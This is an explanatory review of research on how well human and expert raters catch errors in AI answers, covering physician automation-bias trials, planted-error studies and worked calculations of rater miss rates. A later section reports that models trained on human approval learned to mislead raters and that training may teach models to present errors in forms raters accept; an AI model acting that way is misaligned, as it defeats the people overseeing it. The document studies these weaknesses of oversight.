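The percentages are uncertain. Each student answered just one faulty question and one sound one, and the main result depends on a difference of a few people in groups of 15 and 17. In the second experiment, the increase in "can't say" answers and the drop in "Switzerland" answers could both have been due to chance. Song and Schwarz also expect the effect to disappear when readers realise that the font is causing the difficulty, which someone reading a whole document in brush script would do quickly. It would take a much larger experiment, with dozens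 of questions, to justify changing how a text is printed.

If the effect is real, then on Song and Schwarz's account readers are more likely to miss an error in clear type and smooth prose than in an ugly, cramped paragraph, because nothing in the easier text makes them hesitate.

### Money for right answers

The chance to earn an extra €12 had little effect in one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's four experiments, which is some evidence against the possibility that readers who know better just don't try hard enough. The four experiments had just over 900 participants in total, and another of them repeated the offer. In both, one group of students gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, another group gained or lost 15 cents, and a third received only the flat fee of €4. Choosing "don't know" cost nothing.

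In the repeat, the students who could earn the most answered 7.49 of the 20 faulty questions as though they were sound, against 8.24 for those with no bonus, a difference well within chance. Speckmann and Unkelbach then pooled the results from all 613 students:

| Average answers to 20 faulty questions | No bonus | Up to €6 | Up to €12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered as though sound | 8.92 | 8.24 | 7.78 |
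| Correctly flagged as unanswerable | 8.75 | 8.96 | 9.13 |
| "Don't know" | 1.75 | 2.28 | 2.37 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Money reduced the number of errors that students fell for by a little over one in 20. More than half of that reduction came from extra "don't know" answers, and the total number of correct answers didn't reliably change. The students became more cautious but not noticeably better at finding errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach estimate that they paid about €4 for each error that a student no longer fell for.

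The wording of one answer option may have mattered about as much as the money. In the first experiment, the option for faulty questions read "can't say", which a student could take to mean "I don't know". In the second, it read "This question can't be answered in this form", and students fell for an average of 7.77 errors, compared with 8.85 in the first. Different students took part in each experiment, so the wording may not be the reason, but it is easy to tell people clearly what they are allowed to object to.

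The payment scheme shows why money has so little effect. A student who gains 30 cents for a right answer, loses 30 cents for a wrong one and gets nothing for "don't know" should answer whenever she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. The bonus therefore changes the behaviour of people who are already unsure. Beucler and colleagues' participants, even when rushed, were about 72% confident in their wrong answers to faulty questions, so a student with that much confidence who wants the money should answer "two".

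## Experts judging AI-generated answers

Small payments didn't make students much better at finding errors in Moses questions. Expert raters, who are paid to judge AI answers in their own field, should have an advantage over those students because they know the subject and finding errors is their job. Most of the experts researchers have tested with wrong AI output are physicians. The experiments seldom include a knowledge check, so it's hard to tell whether an expert who missed an error didn't know the fact or knew it and didn't use it.

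### Altered claims in research reports

Some AI systems search the literature and write long surveys with citations, known as deep research reports. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, paid doctoral students to check such reports in fields that included control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Their procedure resembles the planted-error experiments:

1. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where he or she had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author.
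2. Three AI systems wrote reports in answer, and the student picked the three reports that he or she felt most confident about checking, one from each system.
3. The researchers sampled about 40 claims from each report, favouring important and risky ones. Among them they hid claims whose status they already knew. A few were true and easy to verify. The rest were sentences from the reports that the researchers had altered to make them wrong.
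4. The students labelled each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradicted by the literature.

The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. Even so, they judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, while reporting high confidence in their verdicts.

The students' 60.8% accuracy covers both true and altered claims, so it gives only a range for the share of altered claims they missed. The test set contained 120 altered claims and 23 true ones, and the students judged 87 of the 143 correctly. If they approved all 23 true claims, they caught 64 altered ones and missed 47%. If they wrongly rejected every true claim, they caught 87 altered ones and missed 28%. The real miss rate lies between these figures, and it was above 40% if they approved more than two-thirds of the true claims. A student who rejected everything unread would have scored 84% on these items,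 but would also have rejected the roughly three-quarters of ordinary claims that were sound.

It is unclear how many of the misses were cases of knowledge neglect, because Huang and colleagues didn't test what the students knew beforehand and planted several kinds of error. Some errors reversed cause and effect or dropped a qualification, and a specialist may well have known enough to notice. Others cited a nonexistent source or credited a finding to the wrong paper, which few people could catch from memory. Checking a hard claim can take hours of reading, so a student may also have missed an error by giving up too soon.

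About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the students the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The students agreed with the official verdict on 99.3% of them, which is good evidence that the planted errors were real errors. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they had known the facts all along, because an error such as reversed cause and effect is much easier to see once someone has pointed it out.

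A pilot run suggested that useful expertise is very narrow. Someone who specialised in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about models that look up documents, although both topics are in the same small field. Annotators also got worse as a session went on. These are impressions, without published rates, but they fit the earlier suspicion that a degree subject is a rough measure of what a reader can check.

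Older collections of expert judgements have similar problems. In ExpertQA, experts wrote questions in their own fields, language models answered them, and annotators rated each sentence of the answers on a scale from definitely correct to definitely incorrect. Huang and colleagues ran their own AI checker on 200 of these sentences, half from each end of the scale, and it disagreed with the annotators on 90. When other experts re-annotated disputed sentences without knowing which verdict was whose, they often sided with the checker. Because they re-examined only disputed sentences, any error that both the annotators and the checker missed would have gone undetected. ExpertQA also doesn't record the annotators' reasons, so we can't tell whether they didn't know a fact or overlooked it.

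### Right answers kept and given up

When experts answer a question before seeing an AI's answer, their first response also serves as a check of what they knew. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this order with 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw an AI assistant's choice and the medical texts it cited, and could then keep or change the answer. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors, and the invitation to the study hadn't mentioned that some of its answers would be wrong.

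Huang and colleagues had done something similar in a second round. They showed the doctoral students an AI checker's verdict on each claim, with its reasons, and let them revise their own verdicts after warning them that both could be mistaken. The published percentages are detailed enough to reconstruct the counts for both groups:

| Expert's first answer | AI's answer | Doctoral students right in the end | Physicians right in the end |
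|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 of 64 | 467 of 473 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 of 23 (83%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |
| Wrong | Right | 32 of 40 (80%) | 110 of 171 (64%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 of 16 | 0 of 44 |

The physicians saw a wrong AI answer 92 times and gave a wrong final answer in 61 of those cases (66%). In 44 of the 61, they had been wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so they probably didn't know the fact. In the other 17, they gave up a correct answer, which happened in about a third of the cases where they had started with one.

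People sometimes change a right answer just because they get a second look. That seems to explain little here, since only 6 of the 473 physicians' answers went from right to wrong when the machine had also been right. A fairer comparison would be a second look without advice, which Chanda and colleagues didn't include.

Lucky guesses make it hard to tell physicians who didn't know an answer from those who knew it but didn't use their knowledge. If every physician who answered wrongly had been guessing among four options, about 72 of the 521 correct first answers would have been lucky guesses. The questions the AI got wrong were probably harder than average for physicians too, so some of the 48 "known" answers may have been guesses that a physician had no good reason to defend.

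The students kept their correct verdicts more often than the physicians did (83% against 65%), but with only 23 cases for the students and 48 for the physicians, the gap could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because of the warning, or because the students had to weigh one set of reasons against another before changing anything.

When the expert and the AI both started with a wrong answer, nobody in either group found the right one. A second opinion is evidently of little use for correcting errors when both the expert and the AI lack the relevant knowledge.

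Physicians and students also rejected much correct advice, as the third row of the table shows. *Automation bias*, which means following a machine's suggestion against one's own knowledge or the evidence, is only one of the two possible errors. Chanda and colleagues point out that with pure automation bias, people would keep almost none of their right answers, and their physicians kept far more. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 did well on its own, but physicians with access to it showed no statistically significant improvement in reasoning over physicians with ordinary resources.

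### Deliberate errors in medical advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of them got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

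| Average over all six cases | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% |

Blinded reviewers scored the answers. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, describes their rubric as one designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information.

The averages understate the effect of the faulty advice, because they include three cases where everyone was offered sound advice. If the whole 14-point gap in first-choice diagnoses came from the three faulty cases, the gap on those cases was about 29 points, and the physicians offered faulty advice got roughly 62% of them right. Some of these physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

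The 29-point gap combines two effects, so it isn't the share of physicians whom the errors misled. The planted errors led some physicians away from diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. Others didn't know the diagnosis and would have failed with or without the errors, but in the comparison group they could have taken it from ChatGPT's good advice. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group with no AI advice, or a check of what the physicians already knew.

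Other research suggests that some of the loss is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what the participants managed without AI. People who only lacked the answer would have stayed at that baseline, so the drop means that some gave up diagnoses they would otherwise have got right.

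A follow-up trial provides indirect evidence that many physicians have the knowledge to catch errors but need a reason to use it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, all 72 physicians had AI training and could consult ChatGPT recommendations on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour, which the researchers had derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

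A red light signals that the advice may be wrong but doesn't give the right diagnosis, which the physician has to remember or look up. The result is what one would expect if some physicians had the relevant knowledge but weren't using it. Similarly, readers do better when they judge each sentence of a story for truth. But the physicians received the two cues together, so we can't tell which one helped, and putting the word "helium" in bold, another cue to where the error was, didn't protect all the biologists from it.

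### Errors that anyone could check on the screen

Another way to find out whether raters lack a fact is to plant only errors that they can check against the material in front of them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores, with instructions to verify rather than copy.

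The researchers changed 34 of the AI's scores by two points or more. They later discarded 8 of these because the raters' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge outside the video. That left 26, of which 9 were too generous and 17 too harsh.

The raters distinguished the planted wrong scores from the sound ones with an AUC of 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, for a randomly chosen planted score and a randomly chosen sound one, there was roughly a 77% chance that a rater agreed less with the planted one. AUC also takes false alarms into account. The result is still modest, because each planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale and the evidence was on the screen. Lack of subject knowledge can hardly explain the errors they missed, so the cause must be inattention or deference.

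Seeing the AI's scores also cut the raters' average error, measured against the reference scores, from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, Dong and colleagues settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have favoured raters who had read them too. A score for pacing is also a matter of judgement, unlike a fact such as the chemical formula of water.

### Citations, explanations and confident wording

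AI answers come with features that a Moses question lacks. They often cite sources, explain themselves and sound sure. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians to judge whether each cited text supported the assistant's answer, and then compared physicians who had found support with those who hadn't:

| The physician had been right and the AI was wrong | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| Saw no citation as supporting the AI | 23 of 25 (92%) |
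| Saw at least one citation as supporting the AI | 8 of 23 (35%) |

No source can establish a wrong answer, so the physicians in the bottom row had misread at least one source. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the sources covered the right disease or drug but lacked the detail needed to settle the question. This would be another partial match, like the one between Moses and Noah, because a passage about rosacea resembles one proving that the patient has a particular subtype of rosacea.

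The physicians read these passages in favourable conditions. The researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences so that nobody would overlook them, and had removed the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the physicians wouldn't trust a source for its reputation. In a clinic, a textbook's reputation would probably add to the effect.

Still, the citations may not have caused the change of mind, because supportive-looking citations were not assigned at random. A physician who had partly guessed at first may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. There were also only 48 such decisions. Chanda and colleagues call the estimates imprecise and observational, and they propose an experiment that would vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately.

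Studies suggest that explanations have this effect too, as well as citations. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Visual explanations of the recommendations didn't remove the harm. In practice, readers seem to accept the explanation along with the answer, although seeing how the machine reached its answer could in principle help them find the flaw.

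The effect of confident wording on experts is less certain. People commonly worry that language models make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound surer than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it covers did not test it directly. A proper test would show experts the same wrong answer worded confidently and worded hesitantly. It would be hard to keep the hesitant wording from acting as a warning about that particular answer, since a reader who sees "possibly" may check it for that reason alone.

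### More years in the job

The best-known comparison by level of experience used images. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten grades were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

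| Radiologists | Graded correctly, suggestion right | Graded correctly, suggestion wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

Radiologists at all three experience levels graded images about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced were more than twice as likely as beginners to grade the image correctly, but they still got most of those images wrong. Expertise likewise reduced errors without eliminating them among Cantor and Marsh's graduate students. Judging raters on easy material, such as images with correct suggestions, can hide differences in how well they catch errors.

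These percentages don't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. A beginner who accepted a wrong suggestion may not have been able to read the image in the first place. Experience could therefore have helped by making radiologists able to read more images or more willing to trust what they saw. Reading an image is also a perceptual skill, so failing at it isn't quite the same as failing to recall a fact.

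The experiment differed from ordinary practice in ways that would have opposite effects on trust. Ten correct suggestions in a row taught the radiologists to trust the system. But it made errors on 12 of the next 40 images, so anyone paying attention had a good chance to notice and become more suspicious. With a system that is wrong once in a hundred times, radiologists would get little practice at noticing errors.

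Other, more limited evidence supports the same conclusion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify independently. The difficulty of verifying answers may partly explain why trainees agree more often, since they find almost everything harder to verify. The abstracts of the two ChatGPT trials do not break down results by experience.

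Seniority doesn't always help. Huang and colleagues recruited current doctoral students to check research reports because, in their pilot, more senior researchers such as faculty were often less attuned to fine details despite their broad knowledge. A professor may know a field's established findings without having read last year's papers closely, whereas a radiologist with twenty years in the job has spent them reading mammograms, the task that the experiment tested.

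### Details about one patient

Clinicians also check AI-written notes about their own patients, a task in which general medical knowledge helps less. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

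One error is too few to estimate a miss rate or to draw any conclusion about experience. Splints are common in emergency department notes, so medical knowledge alone would not reveal this error. The physician has to compare the sentence with the record of what happened to this patient. This is more like remembering a specific detail, such as whether the tea stood next to an ashtray or a coaster, than remembering a general fact, such as that water contains hydrogen.

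The same audit found six drafts that left something out. Of the 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand for those cases, 21 omitted the same item as the draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing details weren't very important, which may be right. It could also mean that physicians are unlikely to notice an omission they would have made themselves.

*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, also concludes that omissions are hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is absent and no wrong word prompts them to look. It reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, presumably meaning the share of notes that contained one. Much of that improvement was probably because the errors were easy to spot. A misheard word often turns a sentence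 into nonsense, while a language model's inventions tend to make sense.

### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

Experts can also be hard to fool. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the research question from each of two finished but unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of access to a leading model and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a top conference.

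Both reviewers rejected the agent's work. One gave it a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and they rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called "a huge leap". David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute thought the experiments were bizarre and that the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results.

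The reviewers evidently had the relevant knowledge and used it. Nguyen could name the earlier papers whose contribution the agent had largely repeated, which required recalling them. Both men had spent months on the question the agent was answering. Hardly any raters are that well prepared. Even the doctoral students in *DeepFact*, who had published in the same area as the reports, hadn't just written their own answer to the same question.

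Rejecting a paper is also easier than finding everything wrong with it. A reviewer who notices two serious flaws and misses eight will still reject it. Nobody planted errors in these papers or counted how many the reviewers overlooked, so the study gives no miss rate. The papers also had surface faults. Both exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. Africa described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged", roughly the opposite of the fluent, assured prose that people worry about. A well-written paper with the same flawed experiments would have been a harder test.

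The reviewers may also have raised false alarms, since they knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues note that because both papers were bad, one can't tell whether the AI reviewing tools, which also rejected most drafts, were discerning or would have rejected anything. The same doubt applies to the human reviewers, since the sample included no good AI-written paper for them to recognise. Peer reviewers are inconsistent about such decisions even when people write the papers, but these reviewers gave specific reasons that other experts can check against the material Kirgis and colleagues released.

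### What raters believe afterwards

These studies measured detection and deference but not reproduction, which would have required questioning the experts later with the AI's answer out of sight. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study switched to the assistant's wrong answer, that answer was still on the screen. They may have soon forgotten it, or they may have gone on to treat patients based on it.

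Huang and colleagues came closest to a later test, with a session about a month after their students had finished. For ordinary claims, the students repeated or revised their verdicts, and 92.7% of these matched their earlier ones. But the students could see the AI checkers' verdicts and reasons while doing this, and the hidden claims came with an explanation of what was wrong. Neither procedure could test whether a student had come away believing an error.

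In an earlier experiment, biology graduate students reproduced fewer errors from their own field on a later test, so specialists who miss an error in an AI answer may often still recall the right fact when they need it. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study may have learned the assistant's errors. They gave their own answer first and then saw the assistant's, which was stated outright and backed by sources. This resembles the feedback from which younger and older adults learn well, and nobody told the physicians afterwards which of the assistant's answers had been wrong.

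## What expert raters can be relied on to catch

The argument for hiring expert raters is that they know more and so miss fewer errors. Biology graduate students caught more of the errors in biology questions than historians did, and very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than beginners. An expert can also catch a wrong drug dose that a layman would miss even when reading carefully. But experts can still miss many errors. Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

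The argument against relying on experts alone is that the errors they miss are probably not random. They are likely to be mostly plausible errors, meaning false statements close enough in meaning to the truth to fit the context. The people who later use the approved answer usually know less than the rater, so they will miss these errors too. Beucler and colleagues found that ordinary participants caught far more of the errors that were distant in meaning from the truth than of the close ones, but extending this to experts is an inference. One reply is that a mistake that looks crude to a pharmacist may be invisible to her patient, so experts are still useful for catching crude mistakes. A non-expert would also miss the plausible errors. The argument therefore supports adding other checks while keeping the expert.

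### Not knowing and not using what one knows

A rater can miss an error because she doesn't know the relevant fact, or because she knows it and doesn't use it. Readers who pass over a reference to the Atlantic as the largest ocean, an example from Cantor and Marsh, often know that it is the Pacific. But if an AI answer misstates an obscure reaction rate, most chemists have nothing in memory to compare it with.

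Specialists often don't know the answers to difficult questions in their own fields. GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other specialists in the same fields, who held PhDs or were working towards them, chose the official answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the remaining cases, they explained afterwards that they had made a mistake, and discounting those cases raises the figure to 74%.

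About nine of every 100 answers were slips that the experts recognised once they saw the official answer. Some were presumably failures to use what they knew, though others may have been faulty calculations. The remaining 26 disagreements could come from gaps in the experts' knowledge or faults in the questions, and the percentages alone don't show how many came from each.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's leading model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond in September 2026. This doesn't show that the model beats the experts, who scored 65%, by 31 points, because the two scores come from different question sets. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as a subset of 198 questions, selected because the expert validators had answered them correctly and most non-experts hadn't. The experts' score on Diamond must therefore be high, but only because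 their answers decided which questions went into it.

A specialist judging answers to hard questions in her own field will probably often meet some that she can't judge from memory. If she would answer 74% of a set of questions correctly, a model answers 96% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, she would be right and the model wrong on about 3 of every 100 questions, while the model would be right and she would be wrong on about 25. If she rejected every answer that differed from her own, most of her objections would be mistaken.

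Hiring a rater with more knowledge reduces the errors missed because the rater doesn't know the relevant fact, but it does little for errors the rater overlooks despite knowing it. Suppose a rater reads text containing 100 errors and knows the facts that would expose 70 of them. If she misses 20% of those 70 and 90% of the other 30, she misses 41 in total. A better-matched specialist who knows the facts for 95 of the errors, with the same miss rates, misses about 24. A rater who knows the facts for all 100 still misses 20.

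Real experts may do a little better than this, since facts from their own field also seem to come to mind more easily. But some of the graduate students missed errors even in bold type, so recruiting better experts won't reliably remove the 20. Changes to the task, such as having raters answer first or judge each claim separately, are more promising.

### When errors become rare

The next three calculations use invented rates for illustration. In the first, a rater misses 25% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. She checks 1,000 claims from an AI system that often makes mistakes and then 1,000 from a much better system.

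| Illustration 1: 1,000 claims | 20% of claims false | 2% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 20 |
| False claims she flags | 150 | 15 |
| True claims she flags | 40 | 49 |
| Share of her flags that are right | 150 of 190 (79%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |
| Errors left among approved claims | 50 of 810 (6%) | 5 of 936 (0.5%) |

The rater is equally good in both columns, but with the better system more than three-quarters of her objections are wrong. Her approvals are more reliable than with the weaker system, though, because only about one approved claim in 200 is false.

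What the developer does with the flags matters a good deal. If the developer treated each one as proven and replaced the claim with its opposite, the first set would go from 200 errors to 90. The second would go from 20 errors to 54, because the rater's 49 false alarms would become new errors on top of the five she missed.

She could raise fewer false alarms by flagging only claims she is very sure are wrong. But to keep 79% of her flags right with the better system, she would have to wrongly flag only about 0.4% of true claims instead of 5%, without missing any more of the false ones, which would be hard. The calculation also assumes that she still misses 25% of false claims. That is probably too low, since Bottoms and colleagues found that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are less common. If her miss rate rose to 40%, only 12 of her 61 flags would be right.

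A sensible response is to use flags to decide which claims to check again. Someone can look at 64 claims with far more care than at 1,000, and experts seem to be good at rechecking. After the doctoral students had labelled claims in research reports on their own, Huang and colleagues had increasingly capable AI checkers challenge the labels and supply evidence. When a checker disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the reasons on both sides and decided. Over four rounds, the labels' accuracy on the hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%.

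Much of the experts' success must be due to the checkers, since weak checkers would have given them few good arguments to consider. The labels also carried over from one round to the next, so an expert who accepted a good correction once didn't have to find it again. Even so, the experts evidently could recognise a good argument about their field far more often than they could reach the right verdict unaided.

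### Adding a second rater

In the second illustration, half of the errors are plausible. A rater misses 45% of those and 5% of the rest, so her average miss rate is again 25%. The developer adds more equally good raters, and an error goes uncaught only if all of them miss it.

| Illustration 2: share of errors missed | One rater | Two raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible errors | 45% | 20% | 9% |
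| Other errors | 5% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| All errors, half of each kind | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| If every error were equally hard | 25% | 6% | 2% |

If every error were equally hard, two raters would miss 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. They actually miss about 10%, because the errors that the first rater missed are mostly the ones that the second will also find difficult. In general, if *m* is the chance of missing a given error, then

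average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

The chance that both raters miss an error is the square of the average miss rate, 0.0625, plus the variance in miss rates across errors, 0.04, which gives 0.1025. The more the errors differ in difficulty, the less a second rater adds. About 99% of the errors that both raters miss are plausible ones.

This still assumes that the raters are independent within each type of error. Two chemists who learned from the same textbooks may share misconceptions, in which case the second will catch even fewer errors that the first missed. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of correctness, although agreement can't reveal blind spots they share.

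*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of very hard mathematics problems that professional mathematicians had written and other mathematicians had reviewed. A second round of reviews on a random sample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. Epoch AI then had people check the flags. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original set.

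If the 2024 sample had contained errors at that later rate, the second reviewers would have found only about one faulty problem in eight. The comparison is rough, since Epoch AI was still adding problems in 2024 and the earlier ones may have had fewer errors. The mistakes also seem to have been hard to see. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical errors". After the corrections, AI models' scores all rose, so some answers marked wrong under the old key were presumably right.

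A second checker who makes different mistakes from the first is more useful than one with the same training. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93, because their misses overlapped only partly. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study didn't test human reviewers, but any panel should show the same pattern. Pooling should catch most of what individuals miss, but not the type of error that everyone finds hard.

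Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also increase with more raters. If two raters each wrongly flag 5% of true claims, independently of each other, together they wrongly flag nearly 10%. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, the pair would catch about 18 of them, compared with 15 for one rater, but only about 16% of the claims that either of them flagged would be false.

### What training leaves behind

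Developers also use raters' judgements to train models, which changes the errors that raters see next. The third illustration starts with the same 100 errors and the same rater. She catches 27.5 of the 50 plausible errors and 47.5 of the other 50. Suppose that training removes every kind of error she caught and that the ones she missed recur in proportion. Of the 25 survivors, 22.5 are plausible, which is 90%. Her miss rate on the new mixture is

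0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 5% = 41%.

The rater's miss rate has risen from 25% to 41%, but she has not become worse at her job. The model has improved. It now makes 25 errors where it used to make 100, and she misses about 10 of them instead of 25. After another round, nearly all the errors would be plausible and her miss rate would approach 45%. Further rounds with similar raters would still remove some errors, but the raters' approval would be much weaker evidence that a particular doubtful claim is true.

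In practice, training may fail to remove an error that the rater caught, or it may teach a model to present its errors in a form that raters accept. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) trained models on human approval and found that people then misjudged the models' answers to questions 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9%, and the answers had not necessarily become more correct. Those models are old now, but training still rewards human approval.

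Wording may be part of why raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive AI-written text sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people perceived in it. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback disproportionately increases how assertive models sound. If that is right, training could make errors harder to catch without correcting them.

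### From quiz questions to paid rating

Unlike people answering quiz questions, expert raters can open a textbook or search the web, which should help when they don't know a fact. However, people look up what they doubt, and a plausible error gives them little reason to doubt it. Access to sources therefore helps raters less with errors they fail to notice than with facts they don't know, unless they have to check every claim.

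Looking things up doesn't replace expertise. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that highly skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% on GPQA, even though they had unrestricted web access and spent over half an hour on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A physicist asked to judge biology answers may be closer to these non-experts than to biologists, whatever her general ability.

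Unlike readers of a story, raters also know that their job is to judge, and asking people whether a claim is true seems to make them use what they know. But participants in many of the studies already had this advantage. Speckmann and Unkelbach, for example, warned participants that some questions might be faulty, and people still missed many of the errors. A rater whose system is right 98% of the time has been given the same warning but has much less reason than those participants to expect an error in the next sentence.

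Raters are probably less reliable when the text is long. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating AI answers often skimmed or matched keywords instead of analysing what they read. When an answer was fluent and well structured, they tended to fill in gaps, resolve contradictions themselves and treat speculation as reasonable elaboration, and they seldom penalised the answer. Expertise may make gaps and contradictions easier to resolve mentally, since an expert can more readily think of what the text should have said. A tired specialist might supply a missing qualification without noting its absence and approve a sentence that will mislead readers who can't supply it themselves.

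Breaking a long answer into separate claims makes raters less likely to skim it. But it also hides omissions, such as a missing warning, and errors that only show when someone reads the parts together, such as a conclusion that contradicts an earlier paragraph. After checking the claims one by one, raters should therefore reread the whole answer and ask what is missing.

### Choosing raters by what they know

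Researchers often use academic degrees as evidence of expertise. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), ten volunteers checked scientific claims, and the researchers filtered the topics to match each volunteer's field. Three volunteers had a bachelor's degree, five a master's and two a doctorate. One of the fields, behavioural sciences, covered psychology, sociology and political science, and a sociologist probably couldn't judge a claim about memory research from their own knowledge. The volunteers had less need to rely on what they knew, because each claim came with the text of a survey paper and search results, but they still had to recognise which passage confirmed or refuted the claim.

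Huang and colleagues matched people to topics much more narrowly, giving each doctoral student reports in an area where they had published. The students still got only about three in five of the hidden claims right, so matching raters to topics is necessary but not enough. Such close matching is also hard to do on a large scale, because users, not experts, choose what to ask an AI system. Someone still has to rate the answers to questions that no available specialist feels confident about, and errors in those answers may well do the most harm.

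Age is no better than a degree as a guide to which raters will catch errors. Older adults know more general facts than younger ones on average, but they missed more errors in Moses questions. A developer who picked raters by age, or by any other sign of accumulated knowledge, would get people who know more but are perhaps less likely to notice when a text contradicts what they know.

The alternative is to test each rater on the facts that matter. Suppose the answers under review include a claim that a certain antibiotic is safe in pregnancy, and the developer knows the claim to be false. Some time before showing the rater that answer, the developer asks her whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, in the middle of unrelated questions, and doesn't tell her whether she was right. Her verdict on the AI answer then falls into one of four groups:

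| | She flags the false claim | She approves the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| She knew the fact beforehand | Used what she knew | Knew but didn't use it: change the task |
| She didn't know it | Looked it up, reasoned it out or was just suspicious | Didn't know: find another rater or allow more time for research |

A single miss rate combines the two right-hand cells, although they call for different remedies. If most of the rater's misses are in the upper right cell, using a more senior colleague would be expensive and gain very little.

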